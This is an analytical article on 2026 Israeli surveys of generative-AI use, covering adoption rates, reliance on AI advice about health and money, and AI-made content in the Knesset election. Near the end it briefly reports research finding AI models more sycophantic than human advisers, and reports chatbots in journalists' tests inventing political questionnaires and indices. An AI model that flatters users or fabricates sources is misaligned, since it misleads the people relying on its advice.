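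Microsoft leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), this threshold applies to all tracked activity, not just time with AI tools, as many readers assume. It raises the estimate because it removes people who hardly use the computer at all, few of whom would have visited an AI site on it. The estimate is also slightly too high because it counts some people who use AI on both phone and computer twice. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because people who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other.

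Estimates from usage logs aren't always lower than survey results. In Bulgaria, Misra and colleagues put AI use at 25.4% in the first half of 2025, about three points above the official survey. Most of the difference arises because the survey includes people aged 65 to 74. If that group is about a sixth of the survey's population, the share among younger Bulgarians is about 26%, close to Microsoft's 25.4%.

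| Country | Survey | Microsoft's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 22.5% (ages 16–74, 2025) | 25.4% (first half of 2025) |
| Saudi Arabia | 45.2% (internet users, 2026) | at most 30.2% (first quarter of 2026) |
| Israel | 96% (ages 13 and over, 2026) | 38.1% (first quarter of 2026) |

The Saudi estimate is based on the country's rank. RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia ranked 30th in the first quarter and that Italy, which ranked 25th, had 30.2%.

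The match in Bulgaria may be luck, with errors in both directions cancelling out, but it makes it harder to blame the Israeli estimate on Microsoft's method alone. If 96% of Israelis used AI in the sense Microsoft measures, its logs would have to miss about 60% of the country's AI users. More likely, the two figures measure different things, and the 96% includes many people Microsoft's method isn't designed to find, such as those who ask a chatbot something on their phone every few weeks. In the November study, 41% of adults under 35 and 32% of those aged 35 to 54 used chatbots daily. Microsoft's 38% is much closer to these shares than to 96%, although it doesn't measure daily use.

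## How often Israelis use AI, with which tools and in place of what

The 96% counts both people who have used AI once and people who use it all day, so Bezeq also asked how often respondents use it. מנדזיצקי reports that 4% of respondents used AI tools daily or almost daily in 2023, 12% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 58% in 2026. Among AI users alone, the share rose from about 8% in 2023 to 60% in 2026.

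NEWSru.co.il gives 60% for 2026 instead of 58%, probably because it counted only AI users. It adds that 56% hold a continuous dialogue with the tools during the day. Many of them probably return to a chatbot a few times a day, since a literal reading would mean that more than nine in ten near-daily users talk to AI all day.

### How many people use AI every day

Other data support the 50% Bezeq found in 2025, though the rise from 12% in one year looks suspicious, especially since overall adoption made its unexplained jump in the same year. In the Israel Internet Association's index for 2025, 46% used ChatGPT daily and 70% used some AI service daily or several times a week, according to The Jerusalem Post. Bezeq's figure for "daily or almost daily" use falls between the two, as expected. Bezeq's subsidiaries Pelephone and yes also reported that ChatGPT usage grew by 227% in 2025, according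 to The Jerusalem Post. That figure appears to come from usage data rather than a survey, though it may reflect heavier use as well as new users.

The 58% for 2026 is harder to reconcile with the November 2026 study, in which 41% of adults under 35, and fewer of those aged 35 to 54, used chatbots daily. Even if every adult age group matched the 41%, and teenagers made up a tenth of Bezeq's sample and all used chatbots daily, the total would be only 47%. The word "almost" in Bezeq's question and its broad definition of an AI tool probably each account for much of the difference. Perhaps a third of Israeli adults use a chatbot every day, while more than half use some AI tool on most days.

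### Why daily ChatGPT use fell

"Israel Digital Trends 2026", the association's survey from May, found that daily use of ChatGPT fell from 46% to 35%. That is a fall of 11 percentage points, or about a quarter, not 11% as CTech reports. Bezeq found that daily use of AI rose over roughly the same period. Both can be true if people have spread their use over more tools, and the average number of tools per user in Bezeq's survey did rise from 2.7 to 3.3.

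For the two surveys to be consistent, at least 23% of Israelis (58 minus 35) must use AI on most days without using ChatGPT daily. In 2025 the minimum was 4% (50 minus 46). An increase that large in one year is possible. Only 37% of AI users in Bezeq's survey named ChatGPT as their main AI tool, and 32% named Gemini.

The increase in the average number of tools is a poor explanation by itself for the drop in daily ChatGPT use. About 65% of Israelis mainly use one tool, so most of the 3.3 must be programs they open now and then. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together account for only about a third of the increase, and the rest comes from programs such as Canva or others that the press didn't list. Daily ChatGPT use is falling because people are changing their main tool. Someone who moved from ChatGPT to Gemini in the spring still uses AI every day, and may still have both on their phone.

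A single survey found the same pattern in Spain, which rules out a mismatch between pollsters as the cause. AIMC (2026), a Spanish media research association, found that daily use of AI rose by 16.5 percentage points in a year to 36.5%. The share of AI users who use ChatGPT fell by 3.5 points to 74.2% over that year, while Gemini's share rose by 17 points.

The Israeli fall may be overstated, however. The association's survey also shows daily use of TikTok dropping from 55% to 34%, although the share who use TikTok at all rose from 57% to 59%, and Bezeq's survey shows TikTok growing strongly. It seems more likely that the association changed how it asks about daily use, or whom it asks, than that a fifth of the population stopped using TikTok daily within a year but kept the app. If so, part of ChatGPT's fall is also an artefact of that change.

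### Gemini, Claude and their users

Gemini's growth is the best-supported change in the results, because it appears in both surveys at a similar size.

| Tool | Bezeq 2025 | Bezeq 2026 | Association 2025 | Association 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76% | 70% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini | 44% | 64% | 49% | 73% |
| Claude | 13% | 22% | not reported | not reported |
| Copilot | not reported | not reported | 28% | 28% |

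NEWSru.co.il attributes Gemini's rise mainly to young people. In Bezeq's survey 75% of teenagers use it, and in the association's nearly 80% of those aged 18 to 34 do. Most of them were probably drawn by convenience rather than quality, since more than half of Israelis do not know how the tools differ. Google builds Gemini into Android phones and its search page, so people come across it without looking for it. But Microsoft does much the same with Copilot in Windows, and Copilot's use didn't grow.

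ChatGPT is used by 75% of women and 65% of men, and Claude by 16% of women and 27% of men. Women are also more likely to stay with one tool (71%, compared with 57% of men). With about 2,000 people of each sex, gaps of ten points or more are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Work may explain part of the gender gap in Claude use. A Tel Aviv University analysis of Claude usage data describes Claude as a leader in professional use worldwide, and most of Israel's high-tech workers are men. According to NEWSru.co.il, the credit-card company Isracard found that Claude had the biggest jump in paying subscribers. This finding is based on payments rather than survey answers, but it came without a figure, and a tool with few subscribers can grow quickly in percentage terms.

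Most use is non-technical. In the November study, 85% used AI to satisfy their curiosity and 78% to ask about health, but only 25% to write code, as טרבלסי חדד reports.

### Who pays for the subscriptions

Bezeq found that 34% of Israelis, and 48% of those aged 18 to 34, have a paid subscription to an AI service. In a December 2025 survey of 509 adults for yes and Pelephone, the figure was 17%. The surveys are not strictly comparable, but the earlier one's margin of error is only about ±3 points, so subscriptions probably grew a great deal.

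According to מנדזיצקי, 80% of subscribers do not pay for the subscription themselves. About 7% of Israelis therefore pay for their own subscription, and 27% have one that someone else pays for. Among those who pay for their own, 77% spend up to 100 shekels a month (ChatGPT Plus costs 70) and 27% pay for two tools. These last two figures are based on roughly 290 respondents.

מנדזיצקי says that employers pay in many of the cases behind the 80%, but NEWSru.co.il also mentions parents, and a rough calculation suggests that employers can't be paying for nearly all of it. Suppose that six in ten Israelis aged 13 and over have a job. If employers paid for the whole 27%, 45% of workers would have a subscription from work. The Bank of Israel found that 57% of workers use AI at work at least weekly, so nearly four in five of them would have a paid tool. But the bank also found that much of this use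 relies on free tools. Parents, partners and perhaps colleges must be paying for a good share of the subscriptions, and many of those have nothing to do with a job.

### AI in Israeli businesses

The Central Bureau of Statistics found that 54% of high-tech and financial businesses used paid AI in March 2026. In the other sectors, the share ranged from 12% in construction to 26% in services, and another 9% to 17% used only free tools.

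The share of businesses using AI rose from 28% in June 2025 to 39% in March 2026. (JNS's *Israel sees sharp rise in workplace AI use across sectors* describes the 39% as companies that expect to adopt AI within six months, but the bureau's slides report it as current use.) Most of the growth came from outside technology. Use rose from 61% to 65% in high-tech and finance, compared with 17% to 31% in trade and 6% to 21% in construction. The bureau puts the European Union's average at 20% for 2025, so Israeli firms are ahead of most of Europe, though Denmark had already reached 42%.

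A firm counts as using AI whether one employee uses it or all of them do, and how intensively people use it varies a lot between sectors. ynetnews' *At 95%, Israel leads global AI adoption in high-tech sector* reports a survey of more than 500 tech workers, of whom 78% used AI daily. Among high-tech and financial businesses, 76% train staff to use AI and 43% say it has greatly improved productivity, compared with 26% and 21% of other businesses. The bureau suggests that training may explain part of the productivity gap. Programming is also a task that AI does unusually well, so a construction firm would not benefit as much from the same training.

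JNS also reports that manufacturers' use of AI for administration rose from about 14% to 52%. These figures must be shares of the manufacturers that use AI, because only 26% of all manufacturers use it. As a share of all manufacturers, use for administration rose from about 3% to 14%.

The survey found that 39% of parents want a high-tech career for their children, down from 58% in 2021. The exact figures seem to appear only in 商傳媒, which compiled its summary of Bezeq's report from foreign coverage, but they fit Nir David's remark about a 20% fall. Businesses' use of AI gives parents some reason to worry. Israel Innovation Authority's *High Tech Employment Survey* (2026) found that half of the companies planning layoffs in June 2026 said AI had a substantial impact on those plans, up from 29% in December 2025. But the average layoff rate was 2.8%, about the same as at the end of 2025. Since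 2021 was a boom year for Israeli technology, some of the parents' enthusiasm had probably faded before ChatGPT existed.

### Search and websites

商傳媒 is also the only source for the claim that AI has replaced Google as the main way of getting information for 43% of respondents and 54% of teenagers. The 43% figure is plausible, since half of adults in the December 2025 survey for yes and Pelephone said they use AI instead of Google. One would expect that share to be higher than 43%, because people can use AI instead of Google for some questions and still rely mainly on Google. Both surveys come from the same group of companies, though. Research at Bar-Ilan University offers an independent hint. It showed that students look up physics terms less in Google and Wikipedia and prefer to ask AI, NEWSru.co.il reported in August.

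Some of the 43% who "replaced Google" switched to Gemini, which is also a Google product. Websites that used to get visitors from Google's search page lose them whether people switch to Gemini or to another company's AI.

Among Bezeq's respondents, 45% said they visit content sites less because of AI tools. SIDN, which runs the .nl domain, reported a similar result from a Dutch panel in *AI tools used for more and more searching and browsing activity*. Of those who answered, 57% said they visit websites and use apps less than they did a year earlier because they use AI instead. The panel had only about 150 members, so its result could easily be off by eight points. Neither figure measures how many visits the sites lost, which publishers could check in their own visitor logs. If 45% of people each cut their visits by a fifth and everyone else carried on as before, total visits would fall by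 9%.

### Social networks, sleep and family

NEWSru.co.il lists social networks, streaming and video among the activities people spend less time on because of AI, but the evidence for social networks is weak. Bezeq found that Facebook use among adults fell from 77% to 71% in a year, and that only 18% of teenagers use it. But TikTok grew in the same survey, and a shift from social networks to chatbots should have reduced the use of both. In the association's survey, Facebook's share rose from 88% to 90%.

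Television viewing fell in 2025 because a rise driven by war news had ended, not because ChatGPT usage tripled that year. According to data from yes, the average household watched 9.2 hours a day in 2022, when hardly anyone in Israel used a chatbot, 10.8 hours in 2024 and 9.1 in 2025.

The only evidence on sleep and on time with family and friends is the respondents' own impressions, with a third reporting a loss in each case. וולמן reports that nearly 80% also say AI saves them time, so at least one in ten must believe that it both saves them time and reduces their sleep. Both can be true, since a student may finish an essay in half the time and then talk to the chatbot until two in the morning.

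### What Bezeq's network shows

Bezeq reports that its private customers' AI activity tripled in three months. This is the main evidence that doesn't come from a survey. After the October tour of the tunnels, מנדזיצקי said the company counts the use of chatbots, learning tools, task planners and AI personal assistants over home internet connections. Bezeq speaks of yearly growth of thousands of percent, because tripling every three months for a year would multiply the traffic by 81.

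Nearly everyone Bezeq surveys already uses AI, so new users can't account for growth like that. The volume per user must be rising, and מנדזיצקי's article suggests how. People now upload photographs of restaurant dishes to get a recipe, pictures of foreign text to translate and recordings to transcribe, and AI agents send data from the home on their user's behalf. A picture contains far more data than a typed question. To take invented numbers, if a household exchanges 200 kilobytes of text a day with chatbots, or 1.4 megabytes a week, adding one 2.8-megabyte photograph a week would triple its AI traffic without tripling how often it uses AI.

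The tripling also started from a low base, so it was not hard to achieve. CTech gives Bezeq's average traffic as about 20 gigabytes a day, presumably per household, since yes and Pelephone put the average household at 700 gigabytes a month. The invented household's 600 kilobytes a day after the tripling would be 0.003% of those 20 gigabytes. Households that make videos or run agents use far more.

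The season may also have contributed to the rise. Schools were closed in late July, three months before the tour, and the count includes learning tools. Bezeq did not give a comparison with October 2025, which would remove this effect.

So the traffic data support the survey on one point, that AI use was still growing quickly in the autumn of 2026. They can't confirm the 58%, because the amount of traffic doesn't show how many people produced it or on how many days. They also leave out offices and the customers of Bezeq's competitors, who make up most of the market. Because web traffic is encrypted, an internet provider can usually see which service a customer connects to but not what the customer does there, so an AI summary on Google's results page looks like any other search.

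Counting visitors would give a better estimate of how many people use AI. A team at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, does this in *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, which estimates how many different people visited the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each month from February 2024 to March 2026. Someone who uploads a hundred photographs counts once. But the measure covers only the chatbots' websites, so it misses people who use only the phone app, who may well include many of the teenagers in Bezeq's survey.

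## Accepting AI advice despite doubts

In Bezeq's survey, 34% of respondents said they accept an AI tool's recommendation without being sure of it. This is a mistake only if they would have decided better without the tool, which the survey didn't test.

### What respondents said

The survey also found that 45% find it easy to shift some of the blame for a mistake to AI, 43% would sometimes rather rely on it than decide alone, and 42% settle for its first answers. It is unclear whether these are shares of all respondents or of AI users, but this makes little difference. Since 96% use AI, 34% of AI users would be 33% of respondents.

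The people who take the AI's first answer are not necessarily the same people who doubt it, follow it anyway or blame the AI afterwards. The shares for these four responses add up to 164%, so the average respondent gave 1.6 of them. At most 34% gave all four, and the true share could be zero.

The wording is also ambiguous. וולמן writes that people *tend* to accept advice they doubt, which suggests a habit, while מנדזיצקי writes only that they accept it. "Not sure" could mean 90% or 30% confident. Someone who follows a film recommendation with mild doubts can truthfully give the same answer as someone who takes a pill they suspect is the wrong one.

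The 43% compared AI with deciding alone, but those are often not the only options. A person may prefer ChatGPT's opinion of a rash to their own guess and still prefer a dermatologist's to both. The 45% described where they put the blame, but a user who blames the tool for recommending a bad investment still loses the money. Shifting blame does more harm when the mistake hurts someone else, for example when an accountant passes an AI tool's error on to a client.

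Only 23% of respondents distrust AI's answers in general, so at least 11% accept advice they are unsure of even though they don't generally distrust AI. Tali Poleg's explanation, that people want to be rid of the burden of deciding, would fit this group well.

### Acting on advice about health, money, work and family

Bezeq also asked adults whether they had acted on an AI recommendation without changing it significantly. According to מנדזיצקי, 42% had done so in a health decision, 28% in a financial one, 27% in a career decision and 20% in a decision about a relationship or the family.

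Health may rank above family because health decisions come up more often, rather than because Israelis trust AI more about health. Almost everybody makes some health decision in a year, but most people don't consider changing jobs. If only 40% of adults had faced a career decision, the 27% reported for careers would be about two thirds of them, a higher rate than for health. Readers can't compare the areas properly unless Bezeq publishes how many people asked for advice in each. The list doesn't include politics, although JNS reported that a quarter of Israelis were considering using AI or another online service to help them decide how to vote.

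Following AI's health advice is common, whether Bezeq's 42% is a share of all adults or only of those who ask AI about health. The November study by Shenkar, Wikimedia Israel and others gives a rough estimate of how many ask: 78%. If the 42% is a share of all adults, then about 54% of those who ask have followed the advice more or less as given. If it is a share of those who ask, then about 33% of all adults have done so.

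What people did is much less clear, because a "health decision" could be anything from drinking more water to stopping a blood-pressure drug. Following advice unchanged is also not a bad sign in itself, since a user who receives a correct dose and changes it is worse off than one who follows it.

NEWSru.co.il also reports that 74% expect AI to understand them without further explanation. This adds to the concern because health advice depends heavily on details the tool can't guess. A woman who asks about a painkiller without saying she is pregnant may get an answer that would be fine for most people but wrong for her.

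### Older users and health

According to וולמן, 44% of respondents aged 60 and over act on health recommendations from AI, about the same as the 42% for all adults. If 900 respondents were in this age group, the margin of error would be about ±3.2 percentage points.

Older people use AI much less than younger people, which could have lowered this figure. In the November study, 16% of those aged 55 and over used chatbots daily, compared with 41% of those under 35. But older people also have more health decisions to make, so they may follow AI health advice about as often as younger people do.

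Older Israelis also know less about AI's mistakes. In the November study, 59% of those aged 55 and over did not know that AI can give wrong information. If people who know this are as likely to act on AI health advice as people who don't, about 26% of older Israelis (0.44 × 0.59) act on it without knowing that it can be wrong. The real share could be well above or below that, since the figures come from two surveys with slightly different age groups. These people deserve more concern than the 34%, who at least had doubts about the advice.

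### Couples advice and emotional difficulty

Younger people ask AI more personal questions. About a third of respondents aged 18 to 34 had asked it for couples advice, וולמן reports, and "64% of them" had used it to get over an emotional or mental difficulty. "Them" could mean everyone in the age group or only those who had asked for couples advice, in which case about 21% of the age group had done both.

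A survey by psychologists at Tel-Hai, in northern Israel, supports the narrower reading. בליזובסקי (2026), in *בסקר ישראלי, 47% ממשתמשי הבינה המלאכותית שדיווחו על מצוקה קשה פנו אליה*, reports that 29.3% of 584 Israeli AI users had turned to it at least once for emotional support or help with coping. If the sample was random, the margin of error is ±3.7 points. If a third of AI users are aged 18 to 34 and 64% of that group had sought such help, those young people alone would make up 21% of all users, and only about 12% of older users could have done the same. An age gap that large is possible but not very likely.

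The narrower reading easily reconciles the two surveys. The 21% excludes young people who sought emotional help but had never asked about a relationship, so the full share for the age group must be at least 21% and could well be 30% or 40%.

Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues published the Tel-Hai results in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. The headline of Gawel (2026), *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, slightly overstates the figure of 29.3%. More importantly, 47% of respondents in severe distress had turned to AI. Distress probably leads people to use AI rather than the reverse, though a survey taken at one time can't establish that. People in severe distress have the most to lose from bad advice, and many are in a poor state to judge it. But those who asked for support didn't necessarily follow the advice they got, and some may have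 only wanted to write down what was troubling them.

### How many people check

The November study is a better guide than Bezeq's survey to whether people verify what AI tells them, partly because more of its design is public. טרבלסי חדד describes its 1,226 respondents as a representative national sample, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of at most ±2.8 points. Like Bezeq, one of the study's sponsors, Wikimedia Israel, has a stake in the subject, because it supports Wikipedia, which competes with chatbots for readers.

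Since 53% knew that AI can be wrong and only about 38% checked its answers elsewhere, at least 15% knew about the risk and still didn't check. The share is higher if some people checked out of habit without thinking of AI as unreliable. Half of Israelis believed that AI's answers are based on up-to-date information, and 41% believed that they are usually accurate.

The Jerusalem Post also reports from the study that 55% regularly read AI-made summaries and then consult further sources, while 28% rely on the summaries alone. These figures look more reassuring than the 38% but can be consistent with it, because people may open a second source without checking anything, as when they click on a recipe that sounded good in the summary. Search engines also show links beside the summary, which makes it easy to read further, whereas chatbot users often have to leave the conversation to find another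 source.

Bezeq found that 42% settle for the first answer, which leaves 58% who dig further, 20 points more than the 38% the November study found checking elsewhere. Many of those who dig further without checking elsewhere probably ask the same tool a follow-up question. This can help when the original question was vague, but it is a weak test of a fact, because the tool may repeat its mistake or abandon a correct answer when challenged.

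The November study also shows a problem with using the 34% to measure carelessness. People can only accept advice despite doubts if they have doubts. Those who think AI doesn't make mistakes will rarely have any, so the figure can leave out the most trusting users.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of Israelis sometimes doubt AI's answers and two thirds of those people accept them anyway. The survey would report 33%. If a public campaign then raised the share who sometimes doubt AI's answers to 80%, and only half of them accepted answers they doubted, the survey would report 40%. The result would look worse even though people had become more careful.

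### When it makes sense to accept doubtful advice

Over-reliance means following AI advice when one's own judgement or another source would have been better. The opposite mistake, which newspapers rarely raise as a concern, is rejecting advice that was better than one's own judgement. Doubt alone doesn't show which mistake a person is about to make.

Take a person who doubts 30 of an AI tool's answers and would get 18 of those questions right alone. If the tool is right on 15, overriding it every time gains three correct answers. If the tool is right on 21, accepting it every time gains three. In general:

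gain from accepting = n × (a − s)

Here n is the number of doubted answers, a is the share the tool gets right, and s is the share the person would get right alone. If the tool gets 21 of 30 right, the gain is 30 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 3, and if it gets 15 right, the gain is 30 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −3.

The totals hide what happens in single cases. One possible breakdown looks like this:

| Who is right | If the tool is right on 15 | If the tool is right on 21 |
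|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 12 |
| Only the person | 9 | 6 |
| Only the tool | 6 | 9 |
| Neither | 6 | 3 |

In the right-hand column, a person who accepts everything makes six mistakes they would have avoided alone, and each is a case of over-reliance. But accepting everything also prevents nine other mistakes. Accepting doubtful advice can therefore be right as a rule, even if it means over-relying on AI in some cases.

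Whether people should accept AI advice they doubt depends on how often the tool is right on the *doubted* answers, which may be far below its overall accuracy. The best rule can therefore differ between two people using the same tool. Suppose Anat and Yossi each ask it 200 questions, it gets 30 of them wrong (85% accuracy), and each person doubts 30 answers. Of the answers Anat doubts, 15 are wrong, so the tool is right on the other 15 and she should override it. Only nine of the answers Yossi doubts are wrong, so the tool is right on 21 and he should accept them.

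Yossi's doubts are about twice as good as chance at finding errors, since 30 answers picked at random would include four or five errors on average. They still don't justify going with his own answer, because he gets 12 of the 30 questions wrong when he does.

His doubts could be a good reason to check. If a pharmacist or a reliable website would give him the right answer to 27 of the 30, he would get six more right than by accepting the tool's advice and nine more than by trusting himself. Checking takes time, so it is worth making a telephone call about a drug dose but not spending 20 minutes verifying a suggestion for a birthday present.

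The severity of the mistakes can also reverse the result. Yossi makes nine errors if he accepts the tool's advice and 12 if he decides alone. If the tool's errors do, on average, over a third more harm than his own, he is better off ignoring it, even though it is right more often. That could easily happen in medicine if the tool handles colds well but occasionally tells somebody with chest pain to rest.

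Bezeq's published results don't break the 34% down by subject, so readers can't tell whether it mostly concerns medicines, which would be alarming, or restaurants, which would be harmless.

### What experiments add

An experiment can measure reliance without depending on what people say about their habits. The usual method is to have a person answer a question, show them the advice, and let them answer again. For numerical questions, psychologists calculate the weight of advice:

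weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely. For example, if a car owner thinks their car is worth 40,000 shekels, an AI tool suggests 60,000, and the owner settles on 55,000, the weight is 15,000 / 20,000, or 0.75.

This measures reliance, but identifying over-reliance requires knowing the right answer. If the car sells for 50,000, the owner's first guess and the tool's suggestion were each off by 10,000, and the compromise was off by 5,000. Adopting the advice unchanged, as 42% of adults say they did in a health decision, would have made the owner's estimate no more accurate. Compromising often works for prices, but it isn't possible when deciding whether to go to hospital.

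The formula also fails when the first answer and the advice are the same. The denominator is then zero, so the weight is undefined, and nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice or would have done the same anyway. Some of Bezeq's 42% must have already thought they should see a doctor, got the same advice from the tool, and gone.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on the effects of using personalised language models over a longer period, summarises several experiments on personal advice. In one, by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and afterwards reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships, which are three of the four areas in Bezeq's survey. Like Bezeq's respondents, they reported their own behaviour, but they had to remember one recent conversation rather than generalise from a year of them. The result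 makes Bezeq's figures on acting on advice more believable, though it doesn't show that following the advice was a mistake.

Landes and colleagues (2026) tested whether people follow an AI's moral advice blindly by varying the quality of the reasons it gave. People seldom adopted advice that came with bad reasons. This is some evidence that the 34% aren't following advice blindly. People who are unsure of a recommendation may accept it when the reasons seem sound and refuse it when they seem bad.

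But moral advice is unusually easy to judge by its reasons, since most adults can tell a poor argument about keeping a promise from a good one. Few can judge an explanation of how two drugs interact, and a chatbot can justify a wrong dose as fluently as a right one. The quality of the reasons is probably a much poorer guide in health, where Israelis follow AI most.

Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared advice from several AI models with advice from people recruited online. The models were more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. In follow-up experiments, such advice affected how people felt about their relationships with others.

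Bezeq's question is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because people seldom doubt advice that agrees with them. If a man is convinced that his brother owes him an apology, and his chatbot's advice confirms it, he has no reason to feel unsure, so he wouldn't count among the 34%. If he then stopped calling his brother, he might not think he had followed advice at all.

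## Whether AI-made content changed votes

In Bezeq's survey, 13% of respondents said they changed which party they voted for after seeing an image, a video or a piece of information that later turned out to be AI-made. Some Israelis probably did change their vote for this reason, but the true share is likely well below 13%, and the effect on the make-up of parliament is likely smaller still.

מנדזיצקי reports that 41% of respondents changed their position on something because of content they later learned was AI-made, and that 48% said online content had made them doubt their own memory. The 48% figure covers all online content, including real content, so it could include people who looked up an old speech and correctly concluded that they had misremembered it.

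If the 13% who changed their vote are all among the 41% who changed a position, nearly a third of the people who changed any position also changed their vote. That share is surprisingly large, since וולמן says the positions were on various subjects, and few changes of opinion lead people to switch parties.

The two accounts also differ on whether people found out that the content was made with AI, as וולמן reports, or that it was fake, as מנדזיצקי reports. An AI-made picture can illustrate a true claim, so וולמן's version covers more cases.

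### Which election?

It is unclear which election the survey's answers about changed votes refer to, because Bezeq has not published the fieldwork dates. וולמן writes that people changed their vote "in the last elections", and מנדזיצקי writes only "in the elections". Israelis elected the 26th Knesset, the country's parliament, on 27 October 2026, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Final Results for Israel's 2026 Elections*, and Bezeq published its report 34 days later. If people answered before 27 October, the last elections were those of 1 November 2022.

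If the answers refer to the 2022 election, the finding is almost impossible to believe. ChatGPT came out four weeks after that election. Image generators already existed, but there was hardly any convincing AI video, and few voters could have seen AI-made content about the campaign. The 13% result would then mostly reflect faulty memories and careless answers.

The 2026 election is the more natural reading because the article was published in November 2026, and that campaign had plenty of AI-made content. The timing is tight but possible. Within 34 days, people had to discover that AI had made something they had believed and then answer the survey, and Bezeq had to analyse the answers and produce a report. An online panel can complete a survey in a few days.

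Kantar may also have surveyed people during the campaign. Some respondents could then have meant that they changed which party they planned to vote for, and they still had time to change back. Even if the survey came after the election, the published result doesn't show whether people learned the content was fake before or after they voted. Someone who found out before voting could have returned to their first choice.

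### Teenagers and non-voters

It is unclear which respondents the 13% is based on, and they may include teenagers and adults who did not vote. מנדזיצקי notes that the questions about acting on AI advice covered people aged 18 and over, but adds no such note to the vote question.

If the reported percentage is a share of all respondents, it implies that an even larger share of voters said they changed their vote. For example, if teenagers were a tenth of the sample, 78% of adults voted, as in October 2026, and no non-voters said they had changed their vote, the share among voters would be about 1.4 times the reported percentage.

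| If the 13% is a share of | Share of voters who changed their vote | Equivalent in Knesset seats (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 13% | 15.6 |
| All adults | 16.7% | 20.0 |
| Everyone aged 13 and over | 18.5% | 22.2 |

It is hard to believe that AI-made content led nearly one in five voters to switch parties. If Bezeq did ask everybody the question, it is more likely that some teenagers and non-voters answered yes, which would suggest that many people did not take the question literally. The calculations below assume the most modest case, in which the 13% refers to voters.

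### Fakes in the 2026 campaign

Israeli authorities had expected AI-made content to be a problem. In July, ynet reported a warning from the Knesset's research centre that AI makes it easy to create thousands of fake accounts and tailor false news to individuals. In August, the police wrote to Israeli technology companies about bots and false information, warning that they could be legally liable if they ignored a real suspicion, וולמן and a colleague reported. The Israel Internet Association later appealed to Google, Meta, TikTok, OpenAI and others to act against attempts to deceive voters, according to Maariv.

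A survey by the association gives some idea of how many people came across fakes. Geocartography questioned 1,005 Israelis for it, and The Jerusalem Post reported the results on 31 August in *Quarter of Israelis consider using AI for election votes, survey shows*. About 71% of respondents had seen false information about the election frequently or occasionally, and about 15% had not seen any. Respondents had also seen AI used to harm or defame somebody, 48.2% of them frequently or occasionally and another 25.6% rarely.

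The 71% includes every kind of falsehood, most of which can be made without AI. People can report only the fakes they recognised, so the survey excludes the ones that worked best. The results also come from two months before the vote, when the campaign had not yet peaked.

Exposure was similar among people on the right (73.3%), in the centre (69.5%) and on the left (68.9%), and gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. Similar exposure is only weak evidence that vote changes partly cancelled out, because people on the left and on the right could have seen fakes that favoured the same side.

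The best-documented AI fake appeared on election day. According to ynet, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu shared a report by the TV station Channel 14 about unusual crowds at Arab polling stations, with a picture that seemed to show many voters in the Arab town of Sakhnin. FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks disinformation, found that the picture was AI-generated. The post drew more than 2 million views, out of just over 3 million for all the misleading posts in the group's study.

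Several of the other falsehoods in the study did not depend on AI. A Telegram channel with 123,000 followers made up a story about a truck carrying 8 million shekels in cash for Arab voters. An account on X repeated an already disproved story that the spiritual leader of the Druze minority had told his community to vote for Likud, Netanyahu's party.

The Sakhnin picture shows why Bezeq's question is a poor measure of such content's effect. Netanyahu was urging right-wing supporters to vote, so the picture's most likely effect was on turnout. A Likud supporter who saw it and voted instead of staying home did not switch parties, and might well answer no to Bezeq's question. The picture could also have moved voters from smaller right-wing parties to Likud, which would count as changed votes but leave Netanyahu's bloc no larger.

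Turnout in Arab communities was in fact exceptionally high. Someone who learned this from an AI-made image and changed their vote could truthfully tell Bezeq that they had reacted to the image, although a real photograph or a plain sentence might have had the same effect.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Advice from chatbots could also change votes, but the 13% doesn't cover it. In the Internet Association's survey, 25% either planned to consult AI *or some other online service* before choosing a party or were thinking about it. The figure therefore includes people who had in mind an ordinary website that matches voters with parties. וולמן left out the other online services in the opening sentence of his report on the survey, writing that one in four Israelis was considering using AI tools.

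Fewer people probably went through with it. ynet cites an October 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which about 8% of Americans had used chatbots for information about the coming elections. Of those, 40% had asked for a recommendation, which is about 3% of Americans. Israelis may be keener on AI, but the gap between considering something and doing it is probably large in Israel too.

On 12 October, Dean Livne, the acting director-general of Israel's Central Elections Committee, advised people not to consult AI about their vote. ynet quoted him as saying that a chatbot's answer changes with the user's profile and is partly biased, because chatbots scan the internet without distinguishing true information from false. Livne also warned that bots on social networks were already calling the election rigged. Walla reported that a senior official at the committee had asked technology companies not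 to recommend how to vote.

Two tests by journalists partly support Livne. Two days before the election, ynet gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same questionnaire, which described a voter who wanted firm security policies along with a regional settlement, a free economy, separation of religion and state, a constitution and a broad government. ChatGPT and Claude ranked Gadi Eisenkot's party Yashar first. Gemini's top match was Together, the party of Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, at 92%, and Grok's was Yair Golan's Democrats.

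ynet took this as evidence that chatbots aren't neutral advisers. However, all three parties belong to the bloc led by Eisenkot. A voter who followed any of the four chatbots would have strengthened the same side, so these disagreements would have moved seats within the bloc. It was also a single profile, and a chatbot may give a different answer when someone asks it the same question twice.

Keren Shahar's test, described in ynet's opinion section, instead compared how the same four chatbots answered different users. With new accounts, the chatbots mostly refused to name a party. They were much more likely to name one when friends and colleagues asked from accounts with a long chat history. ChatGPT at first refused Shahar too, but it named the Democrats after she told it to answer from what it knew about her. Two of the four chatbots also invented political questionnaires and indices.

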